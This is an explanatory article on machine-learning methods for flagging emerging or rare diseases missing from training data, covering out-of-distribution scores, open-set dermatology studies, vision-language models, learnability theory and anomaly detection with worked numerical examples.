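# Machine learning for detecting emerging diseases and rare conditions absent from training data

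## What does it mean for a disease to be absent from the training data?

Diagnostic machine learning uses past cases to estimate what is wrong with a new patient. Developers collect examples such as X-rays, skin photographs, laboratory results or clinical notes, label each with the doctors' diagnosis, and fit a model that predicts the label from the example. The model can identify a new patient's disease only if that disease was among the labels. Research on emerging and rare diseases deals with patients whose diseases are missing from the labels. The field includes classifiers that flag unfamiliar inputs, models of normal data, search tools for rare diseases, genetic sequencing of unknown pathogens, and systems that monitor health records and news for signs of an outbreak.

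Ordinary diagnostic models are built on the assumption that the cases they receive in use belong to the same categories as their training cases. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Researchers call an input that differs from the training data out-of-distribution, or OOD. Lu and colleagues use medicine to illustrate the danger, because a diagnostic model that cannot detect OOD inputs will misjudge unknown diseases.

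### Unknown, too rare, or unusual in form

Sometimes a disease is missing because nobody had described it when developers gathered the data. COVID-19 is the leading example. VEXAS syndrome, a severe inflammatory disease that mostly affects older men, is a less obvious one because its patients were already in the records before researchers identified it in 2020. *Neutrophils take center stage in VEXAS syndrome pathogenesis* (Tambralli and Knight, 2025) reports that about 1 in 4,000 men over 50 carry a mutation that can cause the disease, though not all of them fall ill, and that patients sometimes meet the criteria for older diagnoses such as relapsing polychondritis, giant cell arteritis or multiple myeloma.

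The discoverers of VEXAS found it among people who already had a diagnosis. Beck, Ferrada and colleagues (2021), in *Abstracts from the ISSAID 2021 Periodic Congress*, describe searching the genes of 2,560 people with inflammation-related diagnoses for damaging mutations, and report sixty men with mutations in one gene, *UBA1*. A model trained on hospital records from before 2020 would therefore have learned from some VEXAS patients recorded with the wrong diagnosis. Later records have the same problem. A 2026 case report, *Newly Diagnosed VEXAS (Vacuoles, E1 Enzyme, X-linked, Autoinflammatory, Somatic) Syndrome*, notes that many patients remain undiagnosed, probably because few clinicians know the disorder.

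Other diseases have had names for decades but are too rare to supply examples. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, analysed 3,585 entries in Orphanet, an international database of rare diseases. Of these, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million, and for 2,496 the database had only reports of single cases. By contrast, 149 diseases account for roughly four-fifths of all rare-disease patients, so larger datasets help mainly with those 149. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* uses the same database to estimate that 11,743 South Africans have one of 3,135 diseases with a prevalence of at most one in a million. That is an average of fewer than four patients per disease, so even a developer with every medical record in the country could not train a conventional classifier on most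 of these diseases.

Rarity also depends on the dataset. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, worked with 14,427 skin cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Only 26 conditions had at least 100 cases, the minimum the researchers set for training. Another 199 conditions had fewer, some only a single case. The 26 common conditions made up around 80% of cases in the wider collection from which the data came, so about one patient in five had a less common condition. Abdullahi, Mercurio and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Based Diagnostic Decision Support*, describe the same pattern in clinical records, where a few diagnoses supply most of the examples and others have few or none.

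An atypical presentation is a different problem, because the disease is in the training data but not in the form that this patient has. Heart attacks are the standard example. In *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues (2026) examined 3,501 heart-attack patients in Brazil. Of these, 60.3% had typical chest pain and 4.8% had no pain in the chest or upper abdomen. Among patients whom emergency physicians assessed, 9.0% of those without pain died in hospital, compared with 1.3% of those with typical pain. The comparison does not adjust for age or other illnesses, which may explain part of the gap.

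In the Brazilian registry, emergency physicians recorded no pain in 3.2% of patients, while cardiologists consulting remotely in a later period recorded no pain in 11.0%. How common the unusual form appears may depend partly on who takes the history, which matters for anyone training a model on such records. Better training data could still, in principle, fix the model's error because "heart attack" is on its list of possible answers, whereas no correct answer was available for VEXAS before 2020.

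### Why a closed-set classifier always gives a name

A closed-set classifier is a model that must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. It first computes a raw score for each class. A function called softmax then converts the scores a₁ to a_K into values that behave like probabilities:

p_k = exp(a_k) / [exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(a_K)]

Each value lies between 0 and 1, and together they must sum to one. For example, a skin classifier with three classes, eczema, psoriasis and ringworm, might compute scores of 2.0, 0.5 and -1.0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which total 9.41. Dividing each by the total gives about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 (the small excess over one comes from rounding). The patient may well have eczema, but a photograph of a skin lymphoma that appeared in no training image would get the same probabilities if it produced the same three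 scores, because the formula has no term for a disease outside the three classes.

Softmax also discards how well the image fits the classes overall, because its output depends only on the differences between the scores. Subtracting 10 from each score gives -8.0, -9.5 and -11.0 but leaves the probabilities at 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. A photograph that scores poorly on all three diseases can therefore get the same 79% for eczema as one that scores highly.

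*Recognition Awareness* (2021) interprets a softmax output as the probability of a class given that the input belongs to one of the training classes. Under this interpretation, the probability a doctor wants is the softmax output multiplied by the chance that the patient has any of the listed diseases, which a closed-set classifier does not estimate. If that chance is 10%, the 79% for eczema falls to about 8%.

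In practice the first factor is often close to one, even for unfamiliar inputs. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) found softmax scores "highly peaky" in its diagnostic models, though it used simulated patients. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) give a stronger example in *OpenMIBOOD*, using surgical instruments instead of diseases. When their classifier labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from a different kind of operation, which were absent from training.

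The clinical harm depends on which wrong diagnosis the model gives. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia et al., 2022) describes an international challenge whose test images included categories missing from the training data. The top 25 algorithms misclassified 47.1% of those images as malignant, which would lead to many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic.

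Chest X-ray models tend to make the opposite error, reporting an unfamiliar disease as "no disease". Many of them are multi-label models, which score each finding separately, so the scores need not sum to one, and "no disease" can be one of the labels. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained such a model on three diseases and removed every image that showed any of six others. These six are held-out diseases, which are known diseases that researchers deliberately remove from training to stand in for unknown ones. The model tended to report them as "no disease", though the effect was modest. On images with only held-out diseases, its AUROC for telling disease from no disease was 0.028 lower than that of a model trained on such images without their labels. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5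 is chance and 1 is perfect. The six held-out diseases are also a mild test because they are fairly common chest findings, and a truly new disease might resemble the familiar ones less, or more.

Open-set recognition is the harder task of classifying known diseases while also recognising unknown ones. Liu, Xu and Zhang (2023) add in *Learning Large Margin Sparse Embeddings for Open Set Medical Diagnosis* that the system should forward unknown cases to experts. To do this, the system needs a further score that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

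### A new disease or a new scanner

An image can differ from the training data even when the disease it shows does not. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) separate the possible causes in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*. In a semantic shift, the disease itself is new. In a covariate shift, the disease is the same but the image differs because of another scanner, another hospital's protocol, poor contrast or another population, as when a model trained on adult chest X-rays receives a child's. In a contextual shift, the input is the wrong kind of image, such as a CT slice given to a classifier built for X-rays.

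Much of the literature uses two coarser terms, near-OOD for a new disease in the same kind of image or record and far-OOD for a different kind of input. Roy and colleagues, for example, class an unseen skin condition as near-OOD and a picture of something other than skin as far-OOD. The boundary varies between papers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) creates near-OOD cases by withholding classes from a dataset, which closely matches the clinical question. Gutbrod and colleagues also count some CT scans as near-OOD, even though they show the same people, with the same diagnoses, as the MRI scans that define the familiar data. A good near-OOD result is therefore evidence about new diseases only if the test images contained new diseases and otherwise differed little from the familiar data.

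Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detection methods on microscope images of tumour cells. The best reached an AUROC of 0.92 on near-OOD images, while the other 23 scored between 0.52 and 0.66. But the best method separated images almost perfectly when the scanner and institution had changed along with the cell type, and did much worse on a set from the same scanner and institution in which only the cell type was new. Most of its apparent ability to detect new cell types therefore came from detecting the change in scanner and institution.

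Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that a widely used method, which measures an input's distance from the training data, tends to detect the wrong kind of image well but new diseases poorly. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, reports that current methods for tables of patient data catch obvious departures from the training data but struggle to detect subtle ones.

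Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag images because they come from a new scanner. Some hold that a good model should cope with every covariate shift, and that only new classes should trigger an alarm. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that detectors should flag covariate shifts too, because these range from harmless blemishes to artefacts that make the task impossible, and no hospital can collect training images of them all. That seems right for safety, since an unreliable prediction is worth flagging whatever the cause. However, an alarm about a scanner is not evidence that a system can find new diseases.

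### One strange patient or many ordinary ones

The methods described so far assess patients one at a time, so they can completely miss an outbreak that is visible in the total number of cases. Suppose a hospital admits an average of 20 pneumonia patients a week. If admissions vary at random around that average, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and a week with 45 admissions is more than five standard deviations above the average. Yet each of the 45 X-rays might look like ordinary pneumonia. Syndromic surveillance uses such counts to detect unusual rises in symptoms in health data before anyone confirms a diagnosis.

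A single traveller with an unknown infection, or a man with VEXAS, adds only one case to a weekly total, which is too few to stand out. Flagging that patient requires comparing their data with other patients' data, whereas detecting a cluster requires a reliable record of how many cases are normal for the place and season. Some discoveries depend on finding what a group of patients has in common, even when case numbers haven't risen. Researchers identified VEXAS when they found the same mutated gene in men with different diagnoses.

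### How often an alert is right

Studies in this field often report four measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold the developer chooses, since a lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true cases, and unlike the other three, it depends directly on how common the disease is. In studies of OOD detection, a "case" usually means an unfamiliar input, whether or not the patient is ill.

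Take a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among a million people the results are:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 divided by 10,089, or 0.9%, so doctors would have to follow up about 112 alerts to find one patient with the disease. Yet the detector must have an AUROC of at least 0.89, which many papers would present as a strong result.

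Better sensitivity barely helps. If the detector caught all 100 patients, the positive predictive value would still be only 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, with sensitivity still at 90%, would raise it to 47%. Testing a higher-risk group would have a similar effect without any change to the detector. In a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 100 has the disease, the original 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity give a positive predictive value of 48%.

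## Can a diagnostic classifier tell that a patient has none of the diseases it knows?

Developers can leave a closed-set classifier as it is and add a second output, a score for how unfamiliar the input looks. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system gives no diagnosis and refers the patient to a doctor, which researchers call abstaining. Most of the research is on how to compute the score, and a smaller part is on training the classifier differently so that the score works better.

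### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which is simply the largest of the probabilities p₁ to p_K. A low maximum counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Because softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, a later method called the energy score puts it back:

E = −log[exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(a_K)]

Familiar images tend to have lower (more negative) energy. A third option is the maximum logit, the highest raw score without any conversion. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that it is used because softmax might shrink the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

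Three photographs given to the eczema, psoriasis and ringworm classifier show how the scores can disagree:

| Raw scores | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.5, −1 | 0.79 | 2 | −2.24 |
| 12, 10.5, 9 | 0.79 | 12 | −12.24 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.33 | 2 | −3.10 |

Softmax does not distinguish between the first two photographs, but energy rates the second as far more familiar. The third photograph fits all three diseases equally well, so softmax rates it as the least familiar of the three photographs, while energy rates it as slightly more familiar than the first.

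### Scores from the classifier's features

All of these scores depend on the last layer, which keeps only the information used to choose among the diseases in the training data. Just before that layer, the network represents each image as a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features. Feature-based methods measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

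The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Developers compute the average feature list μ_c for each disease c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features f, the squared distance to the nearest disease is:

D = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which training images vary a lot. Suppose there are two independent features with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image two units from the average along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. An image two units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16, so the method rates it far more unusual.

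Nearest-neighbour methods use the distance from the new image to its closest training image, or to the k-th closest, which is less sensitive to a single odd example. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, they do not assume that each disease's images cluster around a single average. If a disease has two very different forms, the average falls in the gap between them, where there may be no real patients. A strange image in that gap would have a small Mahalanobis distance but a large distance to its nearest neighbour.

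### From a score to an abstention

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice of setting the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar cases as familiar. About one familiar patient in 20 will then trigger a false alarm, provided that future patients resemble those used to set the threshold. This rule does not determine how many unknown diseases the system will catch. Conformal methods add a statistical guarantee about familiar cases, but they do not determine this either.

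The best threshold also depends on how heavily each error is penalized. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022), Google's account of its dermatology research, gives a penalty of 1 to any wrong diagnosis, including any diagnosis of a patient whose disease is not on the list. Abstaining on a patient with a listed disease has a penalty of 0.5, and correct decisions have none. If q is the chance that the disease is unlisted, and p is the chance that the classifier's answer is right when the disease is listed, the average penalty is q + (1 − q)(1 − p) for answering and 0.5(1 − q) for abstaining. Abstaining has the lower average penalty when q/(1 − q) is greater than p − 0.5. If p is 0.79, as in the eczema example, the system should abstain once q exceeds about 22%.

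Roy and Ren call their penalties a simplification, and a missed cancer should clearly carry a larger penalty than a missed rash. A more basic problem is that none of the scores is an estimate of q, the probability that the patient has an unlisted disease. An energy of −2.24 does not correspond to any particular probability, and developers would need cases of unlisted diseases to convert it into one.

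### Training with rare diseases that are already known

This problem can be partly avoided in dermatology, because clinics have some photographs of rare conditions, though too few to train a class for each. Roy and colleagues used these as known outliers. They divided their 199 rare conditions into 68 for training, 66 for tuning the method and 65 for the final test, with no condition in more than one group. The test set had 937 cases of the 65 rare conditions and 1,192 cases of the 26 common ones. They also balanced the groups for skin type and for how dangerous each condition is if untreated.

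Known outliers can be used in training in several ways. Outlier exposure adds a term to the training objective that pushes the classifier to give every listed disease the same probability when it sees an outlier, which lowers the maximum softmax probability. A "reject bucket" is one extra class that holds all the outliers. Roy and colleagues argued that a single class would have to cover very different conditions, so they gave each of the 68 outlier conditions in the training data its own class. Their classifier had 94 classes, and its unfamiliarity score was the sum of the probabilities of the 68 rare ones.

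Summing the probabilities of the 68 rare classes matters because the test conditions match none of them. A photograph of a new condition might get a probability of 0.01 for each rare class and 0.20 for eczema. Eczema would be the most likely class, but the rare classes would add up to 0.68.

To encourage this behaviour, the researchers designed a hierarchical loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

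L = L_fine + λ L_coarse

Here L_fine is minus the log of the probability given to the correct condition, and L_coarse is minus the log of the total probability given to the correct group, common or rare. Suppose a training photograph shows a rare condition, and the classifier gives 0.10 to that condition, 0.50 to other rare conditions and 0.40 to common ones. L_fine is 2.30 and L_coarse is 0.51. If 0.20 moves from the common conditions to the other rare ones, L_fine stays the same but L_coarse falls to 0.22. The coarse term lowers the loss when the classifier recognises that a condition is rare, even if it picks the wrong rare condition.

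| Method | Trained with known outliers | AUROC for unseen conditions | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| Reject bucket | Yes | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | Yes | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Ensemble of five hierarchical models | Yes | 0.830 | 76.3% |

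Most of the improvement over the reject bucket came from splitting the outliers into separate classes, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.783. The coarse term added about 0.01 at λ = 0.1 but reduced performance at higher weights. At λ = 1, the AUROC fell to 0.713 and accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%. The final ensemble combined models pre-trained in different ways, some on everyday photographs and some on unlabelled skin images.

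Detection also improved with more known outliers in training. The AUROC was 0.721 with no rare conditions in training, 0.731 with 17, 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Roy and colleagues note that it had not levelled off, although each addition after 34 brought a smaller gain.

This is some of the better evidence that a classifier can notice a disease it has never seen, because the test conditions were absent from training and the photographs came from the same collection of clinics as the familiar ones. The researchers think the test may be too hard, since some rare conditions in real use would have appeared in training. But the result is far from what a clinic would need. With one type of error held at 5%, whether false alarms or missed conditions, the other was 61.4% even for the ensemble.

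### How the scores rank on medical images

The dermatology study compared only a few scores on one kind of image. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 scores on three tasks: classifying cells in tumour samples, identifying instruments in gallbladder surgery, and separating people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on brain MRI. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for six of these scores.

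| Method | Tumour cells, near / far | Instruments, near / far | Brain MRI, near / far | Average, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.96 |
| ViM (features and outputs) | 0.63 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.38 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.72 |
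| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.70 | 0.49 |

The top method had an advantage because it used validation data that included OOD examples to learn how to weight distances from many layers of the network. Its success on tumour cells came mostly from detecting a change of scanner and institution. Among the other methods, ViM has the best average, about 0.8. It combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features extend in directions where those of the training images hardly vary.

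The energy score did slightly worse than softmax on these tasks, even though it fixes the flaw in softmax shown in the earlier example. Both scores assume that familiar images produce stronger outputs than unfamiliar ones, which was often false here. For instance, the brain classifier's outputs for its "healthy" class were almost the same on scans showing strokes as on familiar scans.

An average AUROC of 0.53 is close to chance. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the maximum softmax probability missed 92% of near-OOD images on average and ViM missed 49%. At those rates, if 50 patients in 1,000 had an unlisted disease, softmax would catch about 4 of them and ViM about 26. Either method would also raise about 48 false alarms among the other 950 patients.

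The brain results look much better, but a high ViM score on a brain scan could mean either a new disease or a change in how the scan was taken. ViM reached 0.98 on near-OOD scans, which included strokes and brain tumours, and 0.99 on scans that had the same diagnoses as the training data and differed only in scanner or type of MRI.

The rankings also differ between fields. Methods that use the outputs do better on everyday photographs, but feature-based methods did better on these medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest this is because medical images vary less, so each class forms a tighter cluster. In the dermatology study, however, Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the number of values they had to estimate. A covariance matrix for 512 features has more than 260,000 entries, and some of their conditions had few cases.

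### Why far-OOD results can mislead

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows how easy it can be to detect an image of a completely different kind. Researchers at the medical software company VUNO used more than 60,000 images to train and test two systems that separate photographs of the retina from other images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and other kinds of eye scan. They compared a deep network with a classical model, a collection of decision trees using 39 simple measurements. Both had an AUROC of 1.000, and the classical model took 31 milliseconds per image at the lowest resolution, compared with more than 180 for the deep network.

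The classical model relied mainly on whether the picture was round, whether it had dark corners and how smooth its texture was. These measurements are good for filtering out misdirected files, but a photograph of a retina with an unknown disease is also round with dark corners, so it would probably pass. Both systems had also trained on labelled examples of the wrong kinds of image.

Detectors can miss even far-OOD images. In the surgical benchmark, most methods did worse on far-OOD images of bowel polyps and eye surgery than on near-OOD images of other surgical instruments. The classifier had a "no instrument" class, and it scored that class higher on the polyp images than on familiar images. "No instrument" may well be correct for a picture of a polyp, and it resembles the "no disease" label that chest X-ray models give to diseases they have not learned.

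### Models that compare images with descriptions

Vision-language models, a newer kind of model, don't rely on a fixed list of trained classes. They learn from images paired with text and convert both into lists of numbers that developers can compare. For diagnosis, a developer writes a short description of each disease, and the model picks the one most similar to the image. If no description is similar enough, the system can abstain.

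Ju, Zhou and colleagues tested several vision-language models in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025). CLIP, a general model, detected everyday photographs mixed in with medical images with an AUROC above 0.99, but its AUROC for unseen diseases was between 0.38 and 0.50. Medical training improved diagnosis much more than detection. FLAIR, a model built for eye images, separated healthy eyes from diabetic retinopathy with an AUROC of 0.94, but its AUROC for flagging glaucoma and macular degeneration as unfamiliar was only 0.54.

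Ju and colleagues raised FLAIR's score to 0.67 by describing each disease's visible signs, such as small bleeds in the retina, instead of giving only its name. Fine-tuning on 50 images per known class raised it to 0.74. Another model was tested on chest X-rays, with healthy lungs and ordinary pneumonia as the known classes and COVID-19 as the unseen disease. Detailed descriptions and fine-tuning together raised its score from 0.54 to 0.78, but that version scored 0.44 on everyday photographs, which is worse than chance.

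These tests may also overstate how well the models perform, because developers train them on very large collections that could already contain the "unseen" diseases. This seems quite likely for COVID-19. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* excluded such models from its comparison for this reason.

Kahya and colleagues applied a similar idea to microscope slides. They represented each known cancer by a prototype, the average of a text description and one example slide, and flagged slides that resembled no prototype. The method needed no further training and did better than 40 others on more than 14,700 slides, including some of rare diseases.

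Prototypes seem well suited to finding unknown diseases, since a classifier can abstain when a case resembles none of them. Few researchers have used them that way in medical imaging. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 486 studies, of which only three had open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection as their main task, compared with 234 on classification. Other studies may include a rejection step that this count does not capture.

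### A blind spot for unexpected colours

The Invisible Gorilla study of 2026 found that an unfamiliar input can be easier to detect when it looks more like the training data, although researchers usually assume the opposite. The researchers trained classifiers on skin images free of ink marks, rulers and colour charts, then tested 40 detection methods on images that had ink or charts. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to a skin lesion, than for black ink.

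To check that colour was the cause, the researchers digitally recoloured the charts and found the same pattern. They also placed small squares on chest X-rays given to a classifier that looks for enlarged hearts. Hearts appear bright on X-rays, and bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect.

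On the real skin images, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the colour differed from that of a lesion, while output-based methods lost 1.5. This is probably because measures such as Mahalanobis distance give little weight to unusual values of features that vary a lot among the training images, as colour does. The first feature in the example with variances of 4 and 0.25 got little weight for the same reason. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap. The output-based methods were less affected by colour but often performed worse overall, especially on the colour charts.

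Missing such marks can harm patients, because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and 9 points on images with black ink. The skin and X-ray tests used marks and squares instead of diseases, so they give only indirect evidence about new diseases. They suggest that a detector could overlook a new sign of disease that looks nothing like the features the classifier learned to use.

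### When is detection possible in principle?

With so many methods failing on one task or another, it is natural to ask whether a better one could work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this mathematically, and an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), sets out the definition in full. An algorithm receives n training cases, all of known diseases, and produces a detector. Let R be the detector's average error on a mixture of known and unknown diseases, and R* the lowest error that any detector of the permitted type could achieve. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

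average of (R − R*) ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows

for every mixture under consideration. The same ε(n) must work for all of them, because nobody knows in advance which unknown disease will appear.

Fang and colleagues proved that detecting unknown diseases is impossible in general when known and unknown cases overlap. As a simplified example, suppose a known disease causes lesions of 0 to 10 mm, with all sizes equally common, and a detector uses only lesion size. In one hospital, every patient has this disease, so the best detector flags no one. In another, half the patients have an unknown disease whose lesions always measure 8 to 10 mm. The best detector there flags lesions above 8 mm as unknown and is wrong for 10% of patients.

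The training data are the same in both hospitals because they contain only the known disease. Any algorithm must therefore produce the same detector for both, however much training data it has. A detector that accepts everyone is wrong for half the patients in the second hospital, and one that rejects lesions above 8 mm is wrong for 20% of patients in the first.

Some of the impossibility results hold even when familiar and unfamiliar cases do not overlap. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection in that setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. But Fang and colleagues found realistic conditions under which detection is learnable, including when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every case.

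Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data needed may depend on the case, and several negative results then become positive. This improves the theory but would help a hospital less, because without knowing what the unknown disease was, its staff could not tell whether they had collected enough data.

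### Do the scores answer the right question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that feature-based scores measure whether an input has unusual features, and output-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. In their view, neither type of score measures whether the input belongs to a new class.

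Training a classifier to separate known classes does not require it to learn the features that would reveal a new one. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. Similarly, a model can learn to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs without learning what distinguishes one cause of pneumonia from another.

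Li and colleagues also tested how well any feature-based method could do, by training a simple classifier on the network's features for labelled familiar and unfamiliar images. It still made errors on difficult sets of everyday photographs, even with features from a very large modern network. Where useful features existed, using only those raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best choice of features depended on the unfamiliar images, and features selected for one set could do worse on another.

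A classifier's uncertainty does not reliably show that a disease is new. The classifier may be uncertain about a rash that could be either eczema or psoriasis, even though it knows both, and confident about a new disease that looks like typical eczema. Li and colleagues found both patterns in everyday photographs. Images with several correct labels were hard to separate from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Across 14 networks, scores based on the networks' outputs missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

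A popular remedy is to train several models, or a Bayesian network that represents many possible models, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Li and colleagues object that the models disagree less as training data grow, even though new classes still exist. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, also note that Bayesian networks are often overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs, but attribute this to the approximations that make them practical to train. In the dermatology study, however, ensembles of five models improved detection scores by roughly 0.01 to 0.02 for most methods.

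Li and colleagues are also sceptical of training on known outliers. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It could then reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A diagnostic classifier trained this way might lose accuracy similarly when a hospital changes its scanner.

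Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, argue for using known outliers because many failures in medicine are foreseeable, such as a scan of the wrong part of the body or a lung disease that resembles a tumour. Their system compares the regions that a lung-cancer model marks as tumour with examples from known outliers. It needed as few as 20 outlier scans and reached an AUROC above 0.935 on chest scans of people with blood clots in the lungs or other non-cancerous conditions.

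That figure is for kinds of outlier that the system had seen in training, though the researchers report that the result also extends to kinds left out. Each kind also came from its own public dataset, so the system may have relied partly on features that predict the label but have nothing to do with the disease, such as which hospital made the scan. The dermatology result is a stronger reply because it avoids both problems. It also fits Li and colleagues' concessions that an "anything else" class can work if its examples represent what will turn up later, and that pre-training on many classes generally helps. An unseen skin condition is likely to resemble at least some of 68 known rare ones. It is much harder to say whether the first cases of a new infection would resemble any disease on a list of known outliers.

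A more practical defence is that a detector can be useful without distinguishing new diseases from other problems. A doctor will examine a flagged patient whether the cause was a new disease, an ambiguous case of an old one or a poor photograph. On this view, some of the false alarms that Li and colleagues describe are reasonable referrals. The detector still does not help patients whose new disease looks like a clear case of a familiar one, because the system diagnoses them confidently and does not flag them.

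## Can a model learn what normal looks like and flag everything else?

In anomaly detection, developers train a model on normal data and flag whatever departs from it, so they do not need a list of diseases. Hospitals have plenty of normal images to train on. Because the model is not trained to tell known diseases apart, it may also keep features that a classifier would discard. Developers preparing for an outbreak can count every earlier image as normal, including those that show known diseases, so that only something new should stand out.

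Normal data can be hard to define. In *Deep Learning for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2020), Fernando, Gammulle and colleagues show a photograph of a healthy bowel that looks very much like one with ulcerative colitis, and a normal heart recording that looks abnormal because of background noise. They add that medical researchers often train with labelled examples of disease, because missing a sick patient is so serious. A system described as anomaly detection may therefore have learned from examples of some diseases.

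### How the models measure a departure from normal

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The first, f, compresses an image x into a short code z, and the second, g, rebuilds the image from the code:

z = f(x), y = g(z), score = average of (x − y)² over all pixels

Training on normal images reduces the reconstruction error for them. The networks should reconstruct an image with a lesion poorly, because they were not trained to compress one. Variational autoencoders also push the codes towards a known probability distribution, so a developer can check whether a new patient's code is unusual as well as whether the image is reconstructed poorly.

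Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from normal images. To examine a new image, a developer first adds noise ε to it:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The parameter a sets how much noise is added to the image, and a smaller a means more noise. The model then removes the noise. Because it has learned only from normal images, it should replace a lesion with healthy tissue. The difference between the original and the result shows where the lesion is.

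One-class classifiers score an image by its features, without rebuilding it. In a common version, a network φ turns each image into a list of features, and training pulls the features of normal images towards a fixed centre c. The score for an image x is its squared distance from that centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². Developers have to prevent the network from sending every image to the centre, which would satisfy the training objective perfectly but leave the network unable to detect abnormal images.

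### Why a model can miss a visible lesion

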